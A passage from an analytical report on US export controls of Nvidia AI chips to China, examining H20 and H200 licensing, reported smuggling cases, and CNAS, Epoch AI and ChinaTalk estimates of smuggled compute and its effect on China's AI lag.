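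But the ban may not have caused much of that smuggling. The smuggled chips cost about $23,000 per H100-equivalent, far less than the same processing power cost in H20s, so buyers who wanted processing power had a good reason to smuggle even while the H20 was legal. Blackwells were also new, and the first B200 diversions in a major US indictment date from April 2025, the month the ban began, so smuggling might have grown that spring anyway.

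Demand on the resale market seemed to fall after Washington promised in July to license the H20 again, which is weak evidence that legal sales displace smuggled ones. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and legal sales did not resume. Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling recovered.

McGuire called Beijing's refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win approval for better chips. He argued that China is so short of compute that even H20s would help. The H200 decision fits this reading, but Beijing has since held back most H200s too, which doesn't fit it well. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwells, or it may want to depend less on American technology, as it says.

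### How many H200s reached China

The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100 and faster memory. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews each licence application individually instead of presuming denial. The Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures, including checks on its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The chips therefore travel from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff, and then to China.

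Within weeks of the rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict chip exports to China (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). In November the committee published licensing records showing that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The approvals cover December 2025 to May 2026 and consist of 579,868 H200s and 300,000 AMD chips (Mark, *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China*, 2026).

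Tencent received approval to buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. McGuire called it "astonishing" that companies on the list got over 30% of the chips. That share is correct for chips approved for sale, but McGuire described them as shipped. Some of the buyers were also added to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses.

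Far fewer chips arrived. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The same article cites a report that Beijing might let in fewer than 200,000 in total, for training only, because it wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips.

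The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion. Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne. That would buy about 96,000 chips at the same price. In the previous quarter, H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the sales yet, or the stockpile may be much smaller than the two people said.

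On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. At the start of December 2026, American rules still allowed H200 sales to China in principle, but Nvidia was not selling any and Beijing had not approved large imports.

### The empty office in Beijing

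The approval for New Matrix, a 17-month-old company, has drawn more criticism than any other. The New York Times reported in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had cleared H200 sales to the company, whose Beijing office appeared vacant, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). Chinese corporate records linked its owners to Wise Road Capital, an investment fund on the department's trade blacklist since 2024. New Matrix was cleared to assemble H200s into computers, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026), so other companies would presumably have been the final users.

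The committee's records support part of this account. Nvidia's applications named New Matrix and Maginfra, a second firm whose office the Times found empty. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called both "fake companies", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). He was more cautious than the Times about the licenses, saying only that it would be a serious concern "if BIS approved the sale" to them. Nobody has published the number of chips meant for New Matrix, or evidence that it received any.

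The case is therefore better evidence of poor screening than of smuggling. The risk of diversion was rated "low" in every application from Nvidia and AMD, including those that named the two firms. Three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. BIS says several agencies consult on its decisions, and Nvidia says the approvals came with strict conditions.

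### What a batch of H200s does to the delay

McGuire estimated that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it "at least a two-to-three-year boost" in computing power. He meant that China's own factories could not make that much compute in a year until 2028 or 2029. This does not mean that its AI models would advance by two or three years.

The formula for delay gives a smaller figure. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, smuggled chips included. Counting each H200 as one H100-equivalent,

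months saved = 12 × ln(1 + chips ÷ 2 million) / ln(5)

| Chips added | Where the number comes from | Delay shortened by |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 million | Everything companies asked to sell | 7.5 months |
| 3 million | McGuire's scenario | 7 months |
| 880,000 | Everything BIS approved, with AMD's chips counted as H200s | 2.7 months |
| 200,000 | Upper end of what Beijing might allow in | 3 weeks |
| 100,000 | Roughly the most that Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales would cover | 11 days |

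These figures are somewhat too high, because China's total compute has grown since 2025 and each batch of chips now adds a smaller share. But if Chinese compute is growing only 2.5-fold a year, McGuire's 3 million chips would save China a full year instead of seven months.

The effect on new models would also be larger if, as McGuire expected, companies used the H200s mainly for training. Divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, 3 million chips would give each company 750,000, nearly three times the number of H200-equivalents in the largest data center when he wrote. Even the small deliveries would then matter more. If DePue's estimate is right, training DeepSeek V4 took perhaps 5,000 or 6,000 H100-equivalents, so a company with 10,000 new H200s could train a model of that size without using its other chips.

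### The argument over selling

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that broad restrictions push other countries to build their own technology and cost American companies the revenue that pays for their research. Developers write for Nvidia's software, and moving to Huawei's takes time and introduces errors, so most have little reason to switch while they can still buy Nvidia chips. Once they have switched, the argument goes, Nvidia may not get them back even if the controls end.

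Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese market gives this some support. Mills puts it at 55% of AI servers in 2025. But the share kept falling after Washington had agreed to allow H200 sales. US permission to sell can't keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software if Beijing decides how many chips they may import. Beijing has also told them to use Chinese chips for running models.

The revenue from the H200 has been modest too, since a 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips comes to $600 million. Responding to the charge that officials had approved everything, Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, noted that BIS had approved only about one chip in four and called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. Sales this small don't help Chinese AI much, but they don't pay for much American research either. The case for selling therefore depends on larger volumes,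 which would shorten the delay by months instead of days.

McGuire thinks compute is the only part of AI in which the United States has a clear advantage. He believes China equals or surpasses it in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, so Washington should be least willing to sell chips. Some people would dispute parts of this comparison, but Chinese developers' complaints about compute support his main point. His forecast of 3 million chips has turned out far too high, largely because of Beijing.

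### Beijing's share of the shortage

In a good experiment, only one thing changes at a time. That was roughly true for about three months.

| Period | American policy | Chinese policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to April 2025 | Allows the H20 | Allows imports | Almost $18 billion in sales |
| April to July 2025 | Restricts the H20 | No known change | More than $1 billion in smuggled chips |
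| From July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Restricts H20 imports | Legal sales do not resume |
| December 2025 to October 2026 | Licenses the H200 | Allows in small quantities | About 10,000 chips each for several companies |

The three-month H20 ban was too short to show an effect on Chinese AI models, since a large training run can take that long. It may have had more effect on what companies could charge or how many users they could serve, but that is hard to isolate because smuggled Blackwells were arriving at the same time. An effect on Chinese chipmaking is also hard to see, because a shortage of memory, not a lack of orders, limited Huawei's output.

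Resale prices and orders for a weaker chip show that Chinese companies wanted more compute than the US and Chinese governments together let them have, so lack of interest does not explain why they turned down the H200. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or about $110,000 per chip, according to AsiaOne. That was about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with US rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

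This matters for the delay because American policy caused only part of the shortage in 2026. If BIS had approved every H200 that Nvidia and its customers wanted, Beijing might still have kept most of them out. Chinese companies could still have used some of those chips over the internet in foreign data centers. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most of each company's licensed allowance has to stay outside the mainland.

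An estimate of the delay should therefore compare today's China with a China that faces no American controls but may still restrict chip imports itself. This makes R smaller, but it is impossible to say by how much, because China's import curbs are partly a response to the American controls. Within a year, Washington banned the H20, allowed it again and then licensed the better H200, which gave the Chinese government good reason not to let its companies depend on American chips.

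## The estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024

In October 2023, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald forecast that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year into China with a concerted effort. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the forecast in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*. Fist and Grunewald guessed that the number for 2023 would be in the hundreds. In June 2025 they estimated that smugglers had brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024. The forecast and the 2024 estimate both come from simulations of how smuggling might work, not from counts of chips.

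### What the 2023 forecast assumed

The forecast built on a longer study, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), which described two routes and estimated how many chips each could deliver in 2025. On the reseller route, many shell companies in countries such as Malaysia and Vietnam buy small batches from Nvidia's distributors and send them on to China. On the cloud route, smugglers set up a few working cloud companies, order chips in bulk and divert most of them.

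Grunewald and Aird's central estimate was 14,000 chips a year for the cloud route and 1,500 for the reseller route. For the cloud route, they assumed about two front companies, each buying 8,000 chips and diverting 80% of them, which gives about 12,800 chips. They weren't sure smugglers would use either route, so their overall estimate was lower, at 5,500 chips, with a 95% confidence interval of 150 to 200,000.

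These estimates applied only if smugglers aimed for large volumes, the Chinese government supported or at least tolerated them, and BIS got no new money or powers to stop them. When Grunewald and Aird wrote, Chinese companies could still legally buy the A800 and H800. The two researchers thought a good enough supply of those chips would almost end the smuggling of better ones. BIS banned both chips that same month, which gave buyers a much stronger reason to smuggle.

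### What reporters found in 2024

In 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024. Their new estimate, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), was 11 times as high, largely because of what journalists had reported in the meantime. In the paper's summary they credit six news outlets with finding large-scale smuggling, but in the main text they name only four: The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, The Information and the Financial Times.

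The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors openly advertising banned Nvidia chips online. Many said they could get dozens a month, and some offered servers with eight chips for $300,000. One student had carried six Nvidia cards from Singapore to China with his luggage and declared them at $100 each. According to Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*, the Journal used buyers, transaction records, customs filings and photos to confirm that the market existed. Semafor's *China’s underground AI chip market* (2024) noted that these quantities could supply a start-up or a small research institute, but not a tech giant.

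A month later, Swanson and Fu's Times article, *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, reported much larger deals. A vendor at the electronics market they visited in Shenzhen said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another business owner showed them photos and a message about a $103 million delivery of servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The research nonprofit C4ADS helped the Times identify 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. Swanson and Fu still described the scale of the trade as "unclear".

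The Information traced one order. An electric appliance company in eastern China went to a broker in Malaysia for 300 servers with 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, according to Liu in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*. The broker helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address. He also rented space in a Malaysian data center so that the chips would be there if Nvidia came to inspect them. The chips went to China some weeks later.

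The largest number came from a Chinese start-up founder, who told the Financial Times that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country (copy of the article posted by Low, 2024). He was guessing from how easy the chips were to find, and he was estimating how many were in China at the time, not how many had arrived in 2024.

The same article reported that small Chinese cloud providers rented out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, roughly 40% less than American providers charged. The Financial Times took this as a sign of widespread smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*. But many of China's A100s arrived before the controls. Grunewald and Aird cite estimates that China had between 40,000 and 200,000 of them in May 2023, most imported legally. H100s in China are better evidence of smuggling because Nvidia never sold them there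 legally.

The three largest orders in these reports were for about 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. They add up to about 9,200, or 7% of the 140,000 that Grunewald and Fist estimated were smuggled in 2024.

### The 132 online listings

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites for H100s and H200s: the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao, and Baidu Tieba, a forum that people also use as a marketplace. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Only some sellers, all on Baidu Tieba, gave the size of their stock. The average was around 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives

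57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

which is the total stock of "around 100,000" in the paper's summary.

That total is probably much too high. At the $300,000 per server that the Journal reported, 1,200 chips would cost $45 million, which is a lot of stock for someone advertising on a forum. Sellers may have been quoting what they could order instead of what they owned, several may have been offering the same batch, and some listings could be fake. But a search like this would miss the biggest deals, because large buyers negotiate directly with suppliers. Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable" and treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists. They used the listings only to check the number of sellers and left the 100,000 figure out of their model, so that figure doesn't confirm the estimate of 140,000.

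### How the model works

The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the number of smuggled chips, and repeats this many times with new values. The appendix gives these ranges for 2024:

| Route | Input | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Vendors selling banned chips in China | 38 to 150 |
| Reseller | Chips each vendor sells per month | 17 to 1,000 |
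| Cloud | Cloud companies acting as fronts | 1 to 10 |
| Cloud | Chips each front buys per year | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Cloud | Share of those chips diverted to China | 40% to 99% |

The range for the number of vendors runs from roughly half to double the Journal's figure of 70. The limit of 100,000 chips per front company is based on a guess that smugglers would avoid orders big enough to make the news. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the reseller route on a large scale and a 20% chance that they used both routes on a large scale. They left the remaining 5% for the possibility that the whole approach is wrong, in which case the computer draws from a wide range of outcomes.

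In one of the 20% of draws where smugglers use both routes, the computer might pick 60 vendors that each sell 100 chips a month, which makes 60 × 100 × 12 = 72,000 chips. It might then pick two cloud fronts that each buy 20,000 chips and divert 60% of them, which adds 24,000 for a total of 96,000. The next draw might use only the reseller route, with 90 vendors that each sell 300 chips a month, and give 324,000.

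Epoch AI describes the CNAS method more simply, as the number of vendors times the volume per vendor. This covers only the reseller route, which produces most of the estimate. The vendor range is 38 to 150, with a geometric midpoint of about 75. The geometric midpoint for sales is about 130 chips a month per vendor, and the range runs from a 7.7th of that to 7.7 times that. At these midpoints, each vendor sells about 1,565 chips a year, and all 75 sell about 118,000. Adding the cloud route in a fifth of the draws raises the median towards 140,000.

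### Why the range is so wide

The range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand can also be worked out approximately by hand. If both inputs follow lognormal distributions, which are symmetrical in ratios, the uncertainty in their logarithms combines like the sides of a right triangle. The standard deviation is about 0.42 for the number of vendors and 1.04 for their sales:

√(0.42² + 1.04²) ≈ 1.12

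The 90% range then runs from 118,000 ÷ e^(1.645 × 1.12) to 118,000 × e^(1.645 × 1.12), or about 19,000 to 745,000. Epoch AI gives a very similar range for the full CNAS model, 17,000 to 772,000.

Sales per vendor account for about 86% of this uncertainty (measured as variance), because they vary 59-fold, compared with fourfold for the number of vendors. Part of that 59-fold range comes from applying one average to every vendor in each draw of the model, so that either all vendors sell a lot or all sell very little. If each vendor had a separate number, the large and small sellers would mostly cancel out. Epoch AI considers the range from the first method unrealistically wide and the range from the second unrealistically narrow. Its own version is a compromise in which vendors' sales differ but are partly correlated.

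The estimate of 140,000 is the median of the simulated outcomes, so it depends on the ranges that Grunewald and Fist chose, especially the range for chips sold per vendor. They calculated from news reports that the average vendor sold about 200 chips a year, but they used that as the bottom of the range (17 a month, or 204 a year). The middle of the range is nearly eight times as high. If 75 vendors each sold 200 chips a year, the total would be 15,000.

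They had reasons to make the estimate higher. Single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips far exceed the average, and reporters may never have heard of the most professional smugglers. But they also acknowledged that journalists are more likely to hear about big orders than small ones, which suggests that a typical vendor sells less than the reports imply. They considered it more likely than not that smugglers brought in over 100,000 chips. For the reseller route alone, the ranges imply a probability of about 56%, so a modest change to the sales range would reverse that conclusion.

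### Testing the estimate

The reseller calculation is simple enough to repeat with other assumptions:

| Assumption | Chips in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 75 vendors, each selling 1,565 a year (middle of the CNAS ranges) | 118,000 |
| The same, plus buyers who bypass the vendors | 144,000 |
| Only the 25 vendors the Journal verified, each selling 1,565 a year | 39,000 |
| 70 vendors, each selling three dozen a month | 30,000 |
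| 75 vendors, each selling the news-report average of 200 a year | 15,000 |

Vendors have reason to exaggerate their stock, because appearing to have plenty of chips attracts customers. The Journal could verify only 25 of its 70 distributors. The others may be real, but the result depends heavily on advertisements. If "dozens" a month means three dozen, the total is much lower than the CNAS median.

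Double counting would also raise the estimate. If one vendor sells a batch to another, who sells it to the final user, the same chips appear in both vendors' sales. The two routes can also overlap. The model counts reseller chips when they are sold in China and cloud chips when they leave a foreign data center, so it would count chips twice if a cloud front sold them through Shenzhen vendors. This overlap affects only the fifth of draws that include both routes.

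Some buyers don't use the advertised market, which raises the estimate. The Information reported that DeepSeek's smuggled Blackwells were installed in data centers abroad and inspected by server companies, and that smugglers then took the equipment apart and shipped it to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). A search of online listings would miss a deal like that. Epoch AI estimates that vendors and brokers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, with a 90% range of 57% to 96%. Dividing 118,000 by 0.82 gives the 144,000 in the table.

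The lowest totals are also hard to believe because reporters are unlikely to have found most of a secret trade in one summer. If smugglers had brought in only 15,000 chips, the three big orders, assuming they all arrived, would have made up more than 60% of the total. Smuggling in the tens of thousands of chips therefore looks well supported, while a total above 100,000 is plausible but depends on undocumented sales.

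Epoch AI's later estimate for 2024 is slightly higher, at 169,000 chips, with a range of 66,000 to 440,000. It is based partly on court cases and reports of missing chips, which CNAS did not use in this way. But it also uses the CNAS ranges for vendors and their sales, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

### Smuggled chips as a share of China's compute

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up 1% to 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. For running models, the range was 1% to 30%, with a median of 6%. They compared the smuggled chips with two other sources of compute, Nvidia's H20s and Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, whose dies came from TSMC or SMIC.

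The shares differ because developers rarely get a chip's full rated speed. Grunewald and Fist assumed that H100s and 910Cs reach 40% of their rated speed in training but only 12% when running models, which depends more on memory speed. For the H20, which has a slow processor and fast memory, they assumed 60% in training and 80% when running models.

These assumptions roughly reproduce the medians. The table below uses Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS estimate into 103,000 H100-equivalents, which is lower than the number of chips because some were older A100s. It counts an H20 as 0.15 of an H100 and a 910C as 0.8. The last two columns multiply the H100-equivalents by the share of rated speed.

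| Source in 2024 | Chips | H100-equivalents | Usable for training | Usable for running models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 140,000 | 103,000 | 41,200 | 12,400 |
| H20 | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 90,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 910C with TSMC dies | 937,500 | 750,000 | 300,000 | 90,000 |
| Total | | | 431,200 | 222,400 |
| Smuggled share | | | 9.6% | 5.6% |

The table leaves out Ascends with SMIC dies. Including them would reduce the shares slightly. Most of the training compute in the table comes from TSMC dies that Huawei obtained by violating the export controls, so violations mattered far more than the smuggled share of 10% suggests.

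The Ascend figure is also the number of chips Huawei could have made from the dies, not the number it had finished by the end of 2024. Using Patel and colleagues' count of 507,000 Huawei AI chips for that year, and treating them all as 910Cs, raises the smuggled share of training compute to about 14%. None of these shares include chips China already had or compute that Chinese companies rented abroad.

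Smuggling has a modest effect on the delay. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer that lost 10% of its compute would fall about three and a half weeks behind, and one that lost 40% would fall almost four months behind. But smuggled chips are not spread evenly across companies. The founder quoted by the Financial Times said that big companies avoided them for compliance reasons, while smaller vendors worried less. Another start-up told the paper that it had bought its H100s from a company that smuggled them in from Japan. Strict enforcement in 2024 would probably have hurt firms like that start-up far more than Alibaba or ByteDance.

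### Nvidia's response and later evidence

In August 2024 Nvidia told Swanson and Fu that it complied with the export controls and expected its customers to do the same, but said it "cannot track products after they are sold". It told The Information that illicit trade would be a burden on its business. In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*.

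Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and Grunewald and Fist suggested that many of those chips were really going to China. Nvidia had a good answer to this point, explaining that customers often used Singapore for billing and that less than 2% of its revenue came from chips shipped there. Sales figures by country are therefore weak evidence of where the chips went.

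Court cases have since contradicted Huang. In a plea agreement, a buyer named Hsu admitted to a scheme that began with a purchase in October 2024. He had initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million through a company called Hao Global, The Wire China reported. Epoch AI counts 1,776 of the chips as having reached China. In a Florida case, prosecutors told the court that a fake real estate company had helped send 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The two cases establish that smugglers diverted chips in the period the estimate covers. But they account for about 2,200 chips, less than 2% of 140,000, and some of those may have moved in 2025.

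Public records contain even less evidence of smuggling. C4ADS (2026) searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total. In Chinese government records, it found 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have contained roughly 440 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since a search for Nvidia products misses chips that smugglers relabel as tea or toys.

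Grunewald and Fist attribute the lack of better data partly to BIS's small enforcement budget. In 2023 they had proposed a way to measure smuggling directly. BIS would keep a registry of exported chips and ask the owners of a random sample to produce them. If 10,000 out of a million chips had gone missing, each check would have a 1% chance of finding one. The number of checks needed for a 90% chance of finding at least one is

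ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) ≈ 229

So a few hundred checks could show whether smuggling had reached that scale, provided the registry was complete and owners couldn't substitute other chips for the missing ones.

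## The estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader estimate of the compute smuggled into China, covering 2024 and 2025 together. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI compute and about 3% of the world's, which is roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of the compute in China. The estimate counts only chips that entered the country, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

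### Two counts of the same chips

Smuggling a chip to a Chinese user involves diverting it from a legitimate supply chain and selling it in China. Epoch AI estimated the two flows separately. It used mainly indictments and press investigations for diversion, and reporting on the resale market for sales. The two estimates should agree because every smuggled chip passes through both stages. Even a Chinese company that organizes its own smuggling usually needs a shell company to buy the chips, and Epoch AI counts the transfer from the shell company to its owner as a sale.

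Having both estimates helps because they are likely to be wrong for different reasons. Investigators may miss a smuggling scheme, and vendors may exaggerate their stock. But the estimates share some evidence, since five cases appear on both lists, including the student who carried six cards in his luggage. Epoch AI also can't tell how many of the chips sold in China during the H20 ban came from the largest diversion case.

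### From alleged cases to 530,000

Epoch AI collected allegations of diversion from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that are known to have failed:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, an American server maker | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out chips | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
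| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Three cases of 400 chips or fewer | 466 | 147 |
| Epoch AI's total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The rows don't add up exactly to the totals, probably because of rounding. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 89% of the compute, partly because many of their chips were B200s, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100s.

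Epoch AI then makes two corrections. It reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It increases the total because nobody has discovered most of the smuggling. In simplified form,

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share detected

For Super Micro, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the alleged chips reached China. For Megaspeed, it assumes that between none and all of the 50,000 did. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median of 80%. The share of smuggled chips detected has a median of about 25%.

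A hand calculation comes reasonably close to Epoch AI's result. Taking the middle of each range gives 106,000 H100-equivalents for Super Micro and 55,500 for Megaspeed. The other cases add 30,000, for a total of about 191,000. Multiplying by 0.8 leaves 153,000, and dividing by 0.25 gives 612,000.

Epoch AI's own median for the diversion side is lower, at about 530,000. One possible reason is that the main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, while a note gives 10% to 60%. If the distribution is symmetrical on a log scale, the median of the narrower range is √(10 × 60) ≈ 24.5%, which is the figure in the note. The median of the wider range would be √(10 × 80) ≈ 28%, and the hand calculation would give 540,000.

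Epoch AI's 90% range for its diversion estimate is 180,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. With every other input at its middle value, a detection rate of 80% gives 190,000 and a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million.

### From vendors to 700,000

Epoch AI estimated the resale side by multiplying the number of vendors by the volume each sells, as CNAS (2025) had done for 2024. It kept the CNAS range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024. For 2025 it used a wider range of 20 to 200, because reporters had published less about the number of vendors and the market could have grown or shrunk.

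Epoch AI also uses CNAS's range for sales per vendor, except during the H20 ban. For those months, it raised the upper end from 12,000 to 40,000 chips a year to allow for sellers as large as Gate of the Era.

Letting sales differ from vendor to vendor narrows the range of the total but raises its median. The middle of the range for one vendor is about 1,565 chips a year, but the average is about 2,700, because a few vendors sell far more than the rest. With a separate draw for each of 75 vendors, every total includes some large sellers and is usually closer to 75 × 2,700 ≈ 200,000 than to the CNAS midpoint of 118,000. Epoch AI's compromise between the two methods should give a result in between.

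The resale estimate can also be roughly reproduced by hand. Dividing by 0.82 adds the chips that bypass vendors and brokers, and the last step converts chips into H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's average for each year:

- 2024: 75 × 2,700 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 247,000 chips, and 247,000 × 0.94 ≈ 232,000 H100-equivalents
- 2025: 63 × 2,700 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 207,000 chips, and 207,000 × 1.71 ≈ 355,000 H100-equivalents

That makes about 590,000 H100-equivalents, before allowing for the larger sales during the H20 ban. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 700,000, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

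### Why the combined figure is 660,000

Epoch AI draws a value from each estimate's distribution and averages the two, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the other estimate of 700,000 than to the diversion estimate of 530,000, even though diversion has more weight, because both distributions have a long tail of high values.

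For example, suppose each side's estimate is equally likely to be 200,000, 600,000 or 1.8 million, so both medians are 600,000. The nine equally likely pairs have averages, in thousands, of 200, 400, 400, 600, 1,000, 1,000, 1,200, 1,200 and 1,800, so the median rises to 1 million. It rises because a high draw raises the average much more than a low draw lowers it. Averaging also narrows the range, because extreme results are rarer when they require both sides to be high or both to be low.

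Two lognormal distributions, one for diversion and one for resale, can be set to match Epoch AI's medians and ranges. Weighting them 60% and 40% respectively, an assumption made here for illustration, gives a combined median of about 660,000 H100-equivalents and a range of about 290,000 to 1.5 million, almost exactly what Epoch AI reports.

The two sides are competing estimates of one number, so there is no strong reason for the combined median to exceed a simple compromise between them. Averaging their logarithms with equal weights gives √(530,000 × 700,000) ≈ 610,000. This is lower than the combined median, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. The narrower range also assumes that the errors on the two sides are largely unrelated, which is less likely because the two sides share cases.

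### How CNAS and ChinaTalk compare

The other main estimate comes from the newsletter ChinaTalk. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria took the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a simulation of 200,000 draws for 2025. These are the medians:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 140,000 | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
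| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure to H100-equivalents, assuming that about a third of the chips were older A100s. ChinaTalk assumed that smugglers in 2024 dealt mostly in H100s and H200s, so it counted each chip as one H100. Epoch AI's own estimate is between the two, with about 83% of the chips from the H100 and H200 generation.

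Epoch AI's total for 2025 is 54% higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI assumes that 30% more chips were smuggled and that each is on average 19% more powerful, because about half are Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. The Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times's reporting on the H20 ban both describe smuggled B200s, which lends some support to Epoch AI's mix.

ChinaTalk's 90% range for both years is about 194,000 to 1.3 million, so the two estimates overlap almost completely. But they are not independent, because both build on CNAS's work and give the Super Micro case a large role. After news of that case, ChinaTalk raised the lower end of its range, and its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

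ChinaTalk also compared its figure for all Chinese compute, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a separate estimate of how much China would need to train and run its models. The two nearly matched. But smuggled chips are only 16% of ChinaTalk's total, so the match is weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled. If smugglers had brought in twice as many, the total would still have been well inside its range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

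### What smuggled chips are worth in months

To convert smuggling into time, one needs to know how much compute China had without it. Epoch AI describes the alleged cases, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, as about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million. The median of 660,000 therefore raised China's total by a factor of (1.2 + 0.66) ÷ 1.2 = 1.55. The delay formula then gives

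months gained = 12 × ln(1.55) / ln(g)

where g is the yearly growth in compute. With 4.5-fold growth, smuggling has shortened the delay by 3.5 months. The result for fivefold growth is almost the same:

| Yearly growth | 290,000 smuggled | 660,000 smuggled | 1.6 million smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
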